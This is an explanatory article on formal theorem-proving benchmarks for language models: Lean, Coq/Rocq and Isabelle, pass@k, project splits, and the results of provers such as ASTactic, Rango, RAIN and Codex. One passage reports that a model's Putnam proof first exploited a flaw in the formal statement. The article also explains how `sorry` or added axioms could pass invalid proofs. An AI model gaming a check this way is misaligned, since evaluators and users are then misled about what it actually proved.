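# Formal theorem-proving benchmarks as measures of mathematical ability in language models

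## What a proof assistant checks and how a benchmark turns it into a score

A formal theorem-proving benchmark is a mathematics test marked by a program called a proof assistant. Each item is a theorem written in a programming language for mathematics, with the proof left blank. The system under test, now usually a language model, must supply the proof, which the proof assistant checks line by line. The score is the share of theorems for which the proof assistant accepts a proof. Well-known examples are miniF2F, with 488 problems from school courses and competitions; PutnamBench, which draws on the William Lowell Putnam Competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada; and CoqGym, whose theorems come from existing projects in the proof assistant Coq.

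Informal benchmarks state their problems in ordinary mathematical language. A final-answer benchmark, such as MATH or GSM8K, checks only whether the model's answer matches the correct one. A graded-proof benchmark requires a complete argument, which a grader marks against a rubric.

According to its website, PutnamBench uses formal proofs because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and no program can automatically check reasoning in English. A proof assistant can check reasoning written in its own language, so it rejects a proof with a gap, however fluent the proof is.

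### Lean, Coq and Isabelle

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) explains one of them, Lean, to mathematicians partly by contrasting it with other software. LaTeX typesets a proof without checking it, and Mathematica computes but isn't used to build proofs. Lean is also not an AI that finds proofs by itself, although people can build one on top of it.

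The kernel, a small core of the proof assistant, decides whether a proof establishes its statement. A much larger body of code around it helps people write proofs. Only the kernel has to be right, because a fault elsewhere may waste a user's time but should not make the proof assistant accept a false theorem.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit that now develops it. Version 4, which current benchmarks use, came out in September 2023. Most of the mathematics available in Lean is in a shared library, Mathlib. Rothgang reports that by August 2026 Mathlib held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions and had 770 contributors. A Lean proof can cite any of these theorems and definitions, much as a proof on paper cites a known result. Lean has become the usual language for AI provers, and it is now used for work far beyond competition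 problems, such as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026.

Coq is older, dating from 1984, when Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet started it at the French research institute INRIA in Rocquencourt. The name alluded to Coquand, to the Calculus of Constructions (the logic beneath the system) and to the French rooster, as the Rocq Prover site explains. In English it also sounds like a slang word. Zimmermann, in *Renaming Coq*, wrote for the development team that users had described harassment and awkward situations, and that some students, notably women, had not learned the system because of its name. Sozeau (2024), in *Coq Development Team Session*, told a workshop that surveyed users were split, with a majority either in favour of a change or neutral; most of the developers were in favour. The new name, Rocq, honours Rocquencourt. The change was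 complete with version 9.0, which the Rocq Prover (2025) team released on 12 March 2025. Benchmarks from before that date use the name Coq, as do most papers about them.

Isabelle comes from the University of Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich. Its most widely used form is Isabelle/HOL (higher-order logic). *The Isabelle Framework*, by Wenzel, Paulson and Nipkow, describes a design in which a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the core's rules of inference can create. Lean's kernel instead receives a finished proof object and checks it. Both designs serve the same purpose in a benchmark, which is to check that a proof is valid.

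A theorem written for one proof assistant must be rewritten for another, and the versions can look different. For example, a 2006 Putnam problem concerns a finite set of real numbers. In PutnamBench, the Lean version uses a special type for finite sets, the Isabelle version uses an ordinary set and assumes it is finite, and the Coq version uses a list.

### Goals, tactics and the word "sorry"

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, can have the type "integer". Propositions are also types, and the objects of such a type are the proofs of the proposition. Proving a theorem therefore means constructing an object, called the proof term, whose type is the theorem's statement. Lean checks the proof by mechanically checking that the object has that type.

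Proof terms are awkward to write directly, so people mostly write tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. Lean's *Tactic Proofs* defines a goal as something still to be proved, together with the assumptions available for proving it, and the proof state as the list of current goals. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more smaller goals. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

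Each goal corresponds to a hole in the unfinished proof term. Peano Lab's *Anatomy of a tactic*, part of a system for teaching how provers work, illustrates this with a goal of the form "A and B". A tactic that splits this goal fills its hole with a partial proof containing two new holes, one for A and one for B, and each appears in the list as a new goal.

Some tactics do one simple thing, such as `rw`, which rewrites a goal using a known equation. Others run a long automatic search, and Isabelle's Sledgehammer even calls outside solvers. Bugs in this automation can't make an invalid proof pass, because the kernel checks whatever term comes out. According to Lean's documentation, the worst a faulty tactic can do is produce a confusing error message.

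A benchmark item usually gives the prover a theorem with the word `sorry` in place of the proof. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) gives a beginner's example, a theorem that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers n and m, ending in `by sorry`. Here `by` begins a proof by tactics. To solve the item, a prover replaces `sorry` with `rw [Nat.add_comm]`. This single line suffices because Lean's library already contains the fact under the name `Nat.add_comm`. The difficulty of a formal theorem therefore depends partly on what the library contains and on whether the prover can supply the name of the relevant entry.

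Lean processes a file that contains `sorry` and prints only a warning. The word invokes an axiom, `sorryAx`, which Lean's *Axioms* describes as able to prove anything. A benchmark must therefore confirm that neither a submitted proof nor anything it relies on contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` does this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems.

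### Putnam 1988 B1 in Lean

Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition is to prove that every composite number can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, where x, y and z are positive integers. The problem statement defines a composite number as a product ab, where a and b are integers greater than 1. It is one of the easiest Putnam problems ever set.

A short calculation on paper solves the problem. Setting z = 1 turns the expression into xy + x + y + 1, which factors as (x + 1)(y + 1). This equals ab when x = a − 1 and y = b − 1, and both are positive because a and b are at least 2. For example, the composite number 15 = 3 × 5 gives x = 2, y = 4 and z = 1, and 8 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 15.

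The formal statement in PutnamBench has these parts:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2,` | for every a and every b that are at least 2 |
| `∃ x y z : ℤ,` | there are integers x, y and z |
| `x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧` | all three of them positive, and |
| `a*b = x*y + x*z + y*z + 1` | with the required equation between them |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, wrote the following proof:

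| Tactic | What it does |
|---|---|
| `intro a ha b hb` | Fixes a and b, and names the assumptions: `ha` is a ≥ 2, `hb` is b ≥ 2. |
| `use a - 1, b - 1, 1` | Supplies the values of x, y and z. Four claims about these values remain, joined by "and". |
| `constructor` | Splits off the first claim, a − 1 > 0, as a separate goal. |
| `linarith` | Proves that goal from `ha` by linear arithmetic. |
| `constructor`, then `linarith` | Do the same for b − 1 > 0, with the help of `hb`. |
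| `constructor`, then `linarith` | Do the same for 1 > 0. |
| `ring` | Proves the equation ab = (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 by rearranging both sides into a standard form. |

The second line contains the whole mathematical idea. `intro` and `constructor` only restructure the goal. `linarith` searches for a combination of the known inequalities that implies the goal, and `ring` proves identities that follow from the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication. Neither can find values for x, y and z. If the model had written `use a, b, 1`, the last goal would have been ab = ab + a + b + 1, which is false for these a and b, so no tactic could have completed the proof.

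The proof also doesn't show how the model chose the values, and the factorization that explains them doesn't appear in it. A model that found the factorization would submit the same proof and receive the same credit as one that tried values until something worked. The benchmark records only that the model found values that work and could express the argument in Lean.

That second ability matters more than one might expect. *PUTNAMBENCH* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested several provers in each of the three languages. Provers in both Lean and Coq solved Putnam problem 1988 B1, but none in Isabelle did. Isabelle provers, however, solved a few other problems that the rest had not. With so few successes, this is weak evidence about the languages themselves, but the mathematics was the same in all three, so something else caused the difference in results.

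### From the problem to the score

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the life of a benchmark item into five steps. The steps for 1988 B1 are as follows.

1. The source problem. Someone sets a question in ordinary language, in this case the organisers of the 1988 competition.
2. The formal statement. A person or a model translates the question into Lean. Graduate and undergraduate students did this by hand for PutnamBench, at an average of about 25 minutes per problem and language, and a second person checked each translation. In B1 the word "composite" disappears, and its definition, a product of two numbers that are at least 2, takes its place.
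3. The prover. A model receives the formal statement, perhaps with the English version and some worked examples, and returns Lean code. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each problem and proved B1 on the first.
4. The kernel check. Lean runs the tactics, assembles the proof term and passes it to the kernel, which accepts or rejects it.
5. The reported score. The harness, meaning the software that runs the test, adds up the verdicts. GPT-4o's proof of B1 was its only success among the 640 Lean problems, so its score was 1 out of 640.

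Two years later, *Aleph prover* (Logical Intelligence, 2026) reported proofs of all 672 problems in the Lean set, which had grown slightly by then.

The kernel is used only in step 4. When it accepts a proof, it guarantees only that the proof term establishes the formal statement, given the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file declares or imports. Lean's own logic uses three standard axioms, but anyone can declare more, and the kernel cannot check whether a new axiom is true. Lean's documentation includes an example in which a single bad axiom yields a proof that 2 = 5. A benchmark that lets a prover add its own axioms is therefore not a valid test, and checking proofs with `#print axioms` is again the remedy.

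Even a proof from the standard axioms assumes that Lean's logic is sound and that the kernel implements it correctly, as Lean's developers note in their guide to validating proofs. The second assumption can be tested, because the logic is simple enough for other people to write their own kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative kernel for Lean 4, which runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib. Since April 2026, a public site called the Lean Kernel Arena has also benchmarked independent checkers against one another. A kernel error is still possible, but it is one of the less likely things to go wrong with a benchmark score.

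The guarantee does not cover steps 1, 2 and 5. The kernel has no access to the English problem, so it cannot detect when the formal statement differs from it. Such mistakes are common enough that Logical Intelligence had to correct 28 statements during its run. The kernel also does not control how the harness counts successes or what help it allows.

A proof assistant also gives no partial credit. As Ulusan and colleagues point out, an attempt that makes real progress and fails at the final step earns the same zero as a completely wrong approach. If GPT-4o had found the right x, y and z for B1 and then misspelled `linarith`, it would have scored the same as if it had no idea how to solve the problem. A low formal score can therefore come from weak mathematics or from weak Lean skills, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

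### Counting attempts with pass@k

A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so a prover may fail at a theorem once and prove it on the next try. Benchmarks account for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k attempts. The direct way to measure it is to make k attempts at each problem, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each problem, and that result can change a good deal when someone repeats the test.

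The usual remedy comes from the testing of programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made a larger number n of attempts at each problem, counted the c successes, and estimated pass@k for the problem as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance that the pick includes at least one success. If there are fewer than k failures, every pick includes a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

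Suppose a prover makes 8 attempts at a theorem and 2 succeed. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only failures. The pass@4 estimate is therefore 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The same eight attempts give a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 1, so a percentage reported without its k gives very little information about a prover.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the success rate, gives a result that is too low on average. In the example, where c/n is one quarter, this estimate is 0.68. Their own formula is right on average if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, any particular k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all possible choices of k attempts leaves that expectation unchanged. The difference between the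 two formulas is small when there are many attempts. For 50 successes in 200 attempts, an example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Chen and colleagues' formula gives a pass@10 of 0.948 and the simpler one gives 0.944.

The programming results of Chen and colleagues show how much k can matter. One of their models solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with a single sample, and 77.5 per cent when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples was correct. A user can reach the second rate only by being able to tell which sample is correct. When the one sample submitted from the 100 was chosen by the model's own confidence, the model solved 44.5 per cent. This is a serious reservation in ordinary programming, because users often lack a complete set of tests for finding the correct sample.

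The objection to pass@k has less force for formal proofs. Anyone with Lean can run a hundred attempts through the kernel and keep the one that passes, so a high pass@100 describes something a user could obtain by generating a hundred attempts. If the proofs were in English, somebody would have to read them to find a correct one.

It is hard to tell from a score how much computation a system used, because an "attempt" has no fixed size. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported their result for COPRA, a system that searches for a proof step by step, as pass@1, although the single attempt allowed 60 queries to GPT-4o. Logical Intelligence started its prover once per problem in each run and raised the spending limit between runs for the problems still unsolved. The 672 successful proofs took an average of 2,538 calls to Lean each, and one took 37,061.

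## CoqGym and testing on theorems taken from existing Coq projects

A theorem in an existing Coq project can serve as a test item without translation, because its author already stated it in Coq and wrote a proof that the kernel accepts. By contrast, students had to translate Putnam 1988 B1 into Lean before it could be used. To build a benchmark from Coq projects, researchers delete some of the proofs, have a prover try to find new ones, and use the remaining proofs as training data. This produces thousands of items with little work. Every item has at least one proof, and there is no English original that the formal statement could misrepresent.

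*GamePad* (Huang, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2018) used 1,602 lemmas (theorems used mainly to prove other theorems) from the Coq proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups of odd order. Given a proof state, its models predicted either the next tactic or roughly how many steps remained, but did not write whole proofs. The best model picked the right kind of tactic about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always guessing the most common kind.

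Huang and colleagues tested complete proofs only on a toy algebra problem that takes nine rewriting steps. The model predicted single steps with 95 per cent accuracy but finished only 14 of 50 proofs. If its errors had been independent, it would have finished about 31. Single-step accuracy is thus a poor guide to how many theorems a prover can prove, and later benchmarks count complete proofs.

### Why CoqGym holds out whole projects

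*Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) introduced CoqGym, which has 70,856 human-written proofs from 123 open-source Coq projects. Yang and Deng split the proofs by project, so no project appears in more than one set. The training set has 43,844 proofs, the validation set, used for tuning, has 13,875, and the test set has 13,137.

CoqGym keeps each project within a single split because lemmas in the same project often resemble one another. For example, CompCert, a C compiler with a Coq proof of its correctness, contains a lemma about composing two relations between program values and another about composing the same relations between the contents of memory cells. The two proofs begin similarly, and the second can cite the first lemma. If a random split put one lemma in the training set and the other in the test set, a prover could succeed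 largely by imitation.

In *Rango*, Thompson, Fisher and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a later dataset. They trained their prover, also called Rango, once with whole projects held out and once with only individual files held out. It proved 160 of 500 test theorems when projects were held out and 184 when only files were. A version that could not look up lemmas and proofs in the project during the test went from 89 to 127. Splitting by file raised both scores but helped the weaker version more, so it also understated the gap between them.

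A held-out project is excluded from the training data, but the prover can still use the project's earlier definitions and lemmas during the test, as a new contributor would. At each step in CoqGym, the prover can use an average of 10,350 premises, meaning anything already defined or proved. The average is 13,340 in CompCert and 661 in the small project InfSeqExt. About six more premises are local assumptions of the current goal.

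In *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant*, Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers (2020) tested their system on the lemmas of Coq's standard library in order. At each lemma, the system could learn from earlier proofs in the same file and from that file's dependencies. Its various configurations together proved 39.3 per cent of the lemmas. The test imitates a user asking for help while writing a library, so the result is a reasonable estimate of how useful the system would be in the middle of a project. It shouldn't be compared with a CoqGym score, which measures how well a prover performs on a project absent from its training data.

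### How ASTactic searches for a proof

Yang and Deng also built a prover called ASTactic, a small neural network trained on about 190,000 proof steps. It generates each tactic as an abstract syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of a piece of code. In the tree for `rewrite H`, for example, the command is at the top and the name of the equation, `H`, is on a branch below it.

1. It encodes the goal, the local assumptions and up to ten other premises as lists of numbers.
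2. It builds a tactic by starting with an empty tree and repeatedly choosing a grammar rule that extends it. Where the tactic needs the name of a premise, the network scores the premises it has encoded and picks one, so it cannot invent a name.
3. It proposes 20 tactics for the current goal, and Coq runs the first. If the tactic works, the prover proposes 20 more for the resulting goal. If a line of attack fails or returns to an earlier proof state, the prover backs up and tries the next candidate. This is called depth-first search.
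4. It stops when no goals remain, or after 300 tactics or ten minutes.

The limit of ten premises is severe when ten thousand are in scope, and Yang and Deng left choosing among all of them to future work. ASTactic could still find neat proofs. The human proof of the identity (r₁ − r₂)r₃ = r₁r₃ − r₂r₃ on real numbers has four tactics and cites two lemmas by name, while ASTactic's proof uses only `intros` and `ring`.

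Yang and Deng compared their model, ASTactic, with Coq's built-in automatic tactics and with CoqHammer. CoqHammer translates a goal into a simpler logic, sends it to four external provers and turns any proof they find into one that Coq can check.

| Method | Test theorems proved |
|---|---|
| `easy`, the best of the built-in tactics tested | 4.9% |
| ASTactic | 12.2% |
| External provers, 20-second limit | 17.8% |
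| External provers, 10-minute limit | 24.8% |
| ASTactic and external provers together | 30.0% |

In the combined system, the external provers tried each goal first, and ASTactic broke up the goals they could not prove. *miniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) cites 30.0 per cent as the CoqGym result, but the external provers alone could prove 24.8 per cent of the theorems. ASTactic added the other 5.2 points, or nearly 700 theorems, which the external provers could not prove whole but could finish once ASTactic had taken the first steps.

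### What a held-out lemma tests

Many of these theorems require little mathematical invention. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the verification of a C program, where a loop has processed an array up to position i. The task is to prove that every entry up to and including i is a valid 32-bit integer, given that every entry before i is valid and so is the entry at i. On paper, the proof has two cases, a position before i and position i itself, and both are immediate.

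An earlier system, AutoRocq, found these two cases and still failed. The assumptions included the fact it needed for the second case, but under the name `is_sint32`. AutoRocq looked up the definition, never substituted it for the name, and used up its budget rewriting other parts of the goal. ProofCoder, built by Afonso and colleagues, made the substitution and finished the proof with a tactic for linear arithmetic.

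Finding the right lemma can be just as hard. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a goal full of symbols for exponentiation whose proof depends on a general lemma for reordering a product. A search for lemmas that look like the goal returns facts about exponents and ranks the reordering lemma low, although a person who knows the library would think of it at once.

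A score on such a benchmark therefore reflects how well a prover can learn the vocabulary of an existing project and continue the work, much of which is software verification. The score also depends heavily on which projects are chosen. Rango proved 83 per cent of the theorems from one project in its test set and 13 per cent from another.

Zheng and colleagues object that each of these benchmarks is tied to a single library, so scores on different proof assistants cannot be compared. They list pass rates of 30.0 per cent on CoqGym, 48.4 per cent on Lean's library and 59.9 per cent on a benchmark for HOL Light, another proof assistant. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the gaps come from the provers or the theorems. Zheng and colleagues add that formal libraries are "closer to software repositories than informal mathematical exposition". Many lemmas are artefacts of how someone wrote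 the code and have no counterpart in ordinary mathematics or in another proof assistant.

The natural reply to the second complaint is that users of proof assistants have to prove these lemmas. Thompson and colleagues note that the code verifying the CompCert compiler is eight times as large as the compiler's own code. In mathematics too, auxiliary lemmas regularly make up more than 75 per cent of the theorems in a Lean project, according to *RLMEval* (2025), a Lean benchmark of research-level mathematics.

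The reply works if the question is how much labour a prover would save, but it is weaker if the question is mathematical ability, since a prover can follow the argument and still fail on `is_sint32`. *RLMEval* leaves out the auxiliary lemmas to concentrate on harder reasoning. The complaint about comparison has no good answer, and the problem arises even within Coq. Thompson and colleagues wanted to compare Rango with a prover that ran only on an older version of Coq, but they found just 496 theorems on which the comparison would be fair.

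### CoqStoq and the language models of 2026

Thompson and colleagues replaced CoqGym with a larger dataset, CoqStoq, which has 196,929 theorems from 2,226 projects. Its test set contains 10,396 theorems from 12 projects, including CoqGym projects that still compiled in Coq 8.18. CompCert supplies 6,091 of these theorems, so well over half of the overall score comes from theorems about one compiler. Rango, a fine-tuned language model with 1.3 billion parameters, proved 32.0 per cent of the test theorems. Before each proof step, it retrieves similar proofs and relevant lemmas from the project.

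Scores then rose quickly. Sun and colleagues built ReCent-Prover, which writes a plan in English, searches for lemmas that fit the plan and reviews its riskier tactics. It proved 138 of 200 sampled theorems (69 per cent), while CoqHammer alone proved 55 (27.5 per cent). CoqHammer's score was close to its 2019 result on CoqGym, which suggests that the newer theorems are not much easier.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built RAIN, an agent that gives a language model a programmer's ordinary tools. It can search the project's files, edit the whole proof and run the proof assistant. When a proof fails, the agent receives the goals and assumptions at the point of failure. Zhou and colleagues tested both RAIN and Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, on the same 100 theorems.

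| Prover | Language model | CoqStoq theorems tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rango | Fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder | 10,396 | 32.0% |
| ReCent-Prover | o4-mini | 200 | 69.0% |
| RAIN | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 100 | 91.0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94.7% (average of ten attempts at each) |

With GPT-5.4, RAIN averaged 92.7 per cent, slightly below Codex. A strong model apparently no longer needs an agent designed for Coq, although RAIN was cheaper to run.

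CoqStoq's projects had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on the original proofs. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues took 100 theorems from Parcas, a project first uploaded in May 2026, a month after the DeepSeek model was released. RAIN succeeded in 93.3 per cent of its attempts on these theorems, so memorized proofs can't explain much of its success.

Long proofs are still a weakness. RAIN succeeded in 95.7 per cent of its attempts where the human proof had at most 30 steps, and in 51.8 per cent where it was longer. The second figure is rough because only 11 of the 100 theorems were in the longer group, but both Yang and Deng and, separately, Thompson and colleagues saw the same pattern with much weaker provers. Most human proofs in these projects are short, so an overall score is a poor measure of performance on long ones.

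*Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models without tools. Each model had one attempt at each of 100 CoqStoq theorems, with no search and no feedback from Coq. The best model proved 12, and Qwen 3.5, with 35 billion parameters, proved none. Yet Qwen3.5-Flash succeeded in 36.7 per cent of its attempts with RAIN, and Zhou and colleagues cite the model card of that same Qwen model for it. The samples differed, and Ryan and colleagues capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, which is very little for a model that reasons at length. Even so, the gap is so wide that it is hard to treat a CoqStoq score as a measure of the model alone.

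With CoqStoq nearly solved, some researchers have moved to harder material from software. Afonso and colleagues used 280 lemmas from C programs and Linux kernel code. ProofCoder proved 60 per cent of them, up from AutoRocq's 47 per cent. Most of these lemmas have no human proof, so some may be unprovable and the maximum score is unknown.

A held-out lemma also comes with its statement already written, whereas people who verify software must decide which lemmas they need. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a full correctness proof for one stage of a compiler. The agent wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours, with human guidance and an earlier proof of a related stage as a template. That earlier proof had taken experts several months. A benchmark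 built from single held-out theorems would not have measured the agent's ability to develop a proof of this kind.

### Why most testing moved to Lean

Rocq remains one of the most common proof assistants for program verification, but most testing of language models now takes place in Lean, partly because interest shifted from software to mathematics. miniF2F appeared in 2021 without a Coq version. Zheng and colleagues pointed to the attention Lean was getting from mathematicians and to its link with the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) cites two later successes for Lean: the formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture by Terence Tao and others, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems.

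Training data then reinforced Lean's lead, as that same project generated 4.7 million Lean theorems with proofs from Mathlib. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) lists the main specialized provers of recent years, including DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Aristotle, and every prover it lists targets Lean. A team with a new prover wants to compare it with these. PutnamBench, for instance, has a Coq portion, but Logical Intelligence reported its complete set of proofs in Lean. Mathlib probably also helped, because it is a single shared library, while Coq's proofs are spread over many projects that compile only with particular versions.

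General-purpose models are not trained for one proof assistant, so there is less reason to keep testing them only in Lean. *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025) provided the Rocq translation that miniF2F had lacked, and Baudart and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 could prove 198 of its 244 test problems with only the Rocq compiler as a tool. With better tools, the model also proved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. One of the ten proofs at first exploited a flaw in the formal statement, and the model proved the intended problem only after the statement was corrected. Another agent built on Claude had solved all 12 in Lean, so using Rocq was at most a modest handicap.

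Rocq's smaller following can be an advantage in a test. Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, chose it partly because models are less likely to have seen solutions to the standard benchmarks in Rocq. On the same 244 problems, with five minutes for each, GPT-5.6 Terra proved 54 per cent with the compiler alone and 88 per cent with a set of tools designed for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 43 per cent with the compiler alone, about half the score of the older Opus 4.6 in the earlier experiment. The five-minute limit is a plausible explanation, since the newer model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics.

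## How miniF2F and PutnamBench turn competition problems into formal statements

A competition problem doesn't belong to any software library, so people can state it in any proof assistant. Zheng and colleagues built miniF2F from such problems in 2021 to make scores comparable across proof assistants. Unlike CoqGym, miniF2F required translating each problem into a formal statement. Many competition problems are awkward to translate because the solver has to find a number or a set, whereas in a proof assistant the solver has to prove a statement.

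### What miniF2F contains

The "F2F" in miniF2F stands for "formal-to-formal", meaning that the system receives a formal statement and returns a formal proof. The format comes from the IMO Grand Challenge, whose organisers proposed it "to eliminate the need for human judges", according to website text quoted on a Lean forum (Commelin, 2019, *F2F*). Zheng and colleagues intended miniF2F as a step towards that challenge.

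miniF2F has 488 statements, divided into a validation set and a test set of 244 each. Zheng and colleagues split the problems at random within each source and difficulty level, so both sets have the same mix.

| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 20 |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) | 15 |
| American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) | 45 |
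| MATH dataset, algebra | 70 |
| MATH dataset, number theory | 60 |
| School and university course material | 34 |

Zheng and colleagues took problems for miniF2F from all five difficulty levels of MATH, an informal benchmark. This gave miniF2F a wide range of difficulty and allowed a rough comparison with models that answer in English.

The miniF2F paper has "Olympiad-level" in its title, but only 20 problems in each half of the benchmark carry an IMO label. At least one of those labels is wrong. Myers (2022) noticed that `imo_2007_p6` is really problem A6 from that year's IMO shortlist. At the easy end, Tsoukalas and colleagues cite an item that requires only arithmetic to prove that 1 × 3³ + 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 = 53.

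miniF2F first appeared in Lean and Metamath, with partial versions in Isabelle and HOL Light. Metamath is a very simple proof assistant with a single substitution rule and no tactics. To compare the two complete versions, Zheng and colleagues trained a language model called GPT-f for each. With one attempt at each test problem, GPT-f proved 24.6 per cent in Lean and 1.3 per cent in Metamath.

MiniF2F attributes most of the gap between the model's Lean and Metamath results to Lean's tactics. One problem is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. In Lean, the model proved it in one line by calling `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with a few supporting facts, including that (a − b)² is never negative. The model did not find a Metamath proof, which requires a very large number of small steps. Stating the same problems in both systems made the comparison fair, but the result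 reflects the tactics more than the model's mathematical ability.

Four years later, *MiniF2F in Rocq* used language models to translate each statement from the English problem and the existing Lean and Isabelle versions. Single attempts produced translations for 68 per cent of the problems. Adding error messages from Rocq and a prompt about common trouble spots, such as complex numbers and finite sums, raised the total to 478 of 488. An expert compared 50 of these with the Lean versions and found six discrepancies, but in all six the Rocq statement was also a correct version of the English. The team left open whether a correct statement is harder to prove in Rocq than in Lean. *ITPEval* (2026) has since aligned 390 items across Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light to test translation in all 12 directions.

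### PutnamBench and the problems missing from Coq

The Putnam competition is much harder than most of miniF2F's sources. It sets twelve problems a year, worth 120 points in total, and Tsoukalas and colleagues note that the median score is typically zero. The problems also need more theory, including limits, integrals, matrices and groups, so the students who wrote PutnamBench's statements had to find the right definitions in each library. This is probably why each statement took them about 25 minutes, compared with about 15 for miniF2F.

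The first version of PutnamBench had 640 problems from the 1962 to 2023 competitions, all of them in both Lean and Isabelle. The Lean set has since grown to 672, while Isabelle still has 640 and Coq has 412. With twelve problems a year, the competitions in that period had about 740 problems, so the first version left out roughly 100. In 2025 Joseph Myers asked for a list of the omitted problems and the definitions missing from Mathlib that had kept them out. Tsoukalas, who had announced the benchmark with colleagues, replied in the announcement's forum thread that no such list existed.

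The larger gap in Coq comes from its libraries. Coq has no equivalent of Mathlib, so Tsoukalas and colleagues had to combine several separate collections. Even basic number types are in different modules of Coq's standard library, and a statement that mixes them needs explicit conversions. For example, Putnam problem 2009 B1 is to prove that every positive rational number is a quotient of products of factorials of primes. In the first Coq version, the factorials were natural numbers, the definition of a prime applied to integers, and the quotient was a rational number. The statement therefore had to convert natural numbers to integers and integers to rationals.

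Some of the Coq libraries could not be used together. MathComp has matrices and groups, but the PutnamBench team knew of no way to build them from the standard library's real numbers. GeoCoq covers a lot of geometry, but it uses its own abstract number system, which has no built-in support for constants such as 16 or 97, so geometry problems with specific lengths could be hard to state. The team later based most of its Coq statements on MathComp and a companion library for analysis. This made some statements much shorter, including the one for 2009 B1, but the number of Coq problems fell from 417 to 412.

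### Multiple choice, word problems and "find all" questions

AMC problems are multiple choice. In Problem 11 of the 2000 AMC 12, two non-zero real numbers a and b satisfy ab = a − b, and the solver must choose which of five numbers is a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab. The miniF2F theorem omits the options and states that the expression equals 2.

This makes the task harder in one respect, because a prover must show that the value is 2 for every a and b that satisfy the condition. A contestant can find the answer from a single example, such as a = 1 and b = 1/2, which gives 2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 2. But the task is also easier in that the prover is given the answer, and three tactics are enough for the Lean proof. For a real contest, Zheng and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to formalize all the options, run the prover on each, and give credit only for a proof of the correct one.

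Word problems raise a different issue, because part of the work is turning a description into equations, and the person who writes the formal statement usually does that part. Zheng and colleagues tried to preserve the problems' original difficulty and discarded those in which the translation was most of the work.

It is hard to say where that limit lies, as a Putnam problem from 1986 illustrates. A rectangle with base b and height h is inscribed in a circle of radius 1, and an isosceles triangle is inscribed in the region that one base of the rectangle cuts off. For what h do the two shapes have equal areas? The Isabelle statement that Tsoukalas and colleagues print contains no circle, rectangle or triangle. It has two equations:

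- b² + h² = 4, because the rectangle's diagonal is a diameter of the circle
- bh = ½b(1 − h/2), because the areas are equal

The theorem is that h = 2/5. Dividing the second equation by b leaves a linear equation in h, which is easy to solve. This was the only problem GPT-4o proved in Isabelle. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that the official solution is also algebraic, but a student has to find the equations before solving them.

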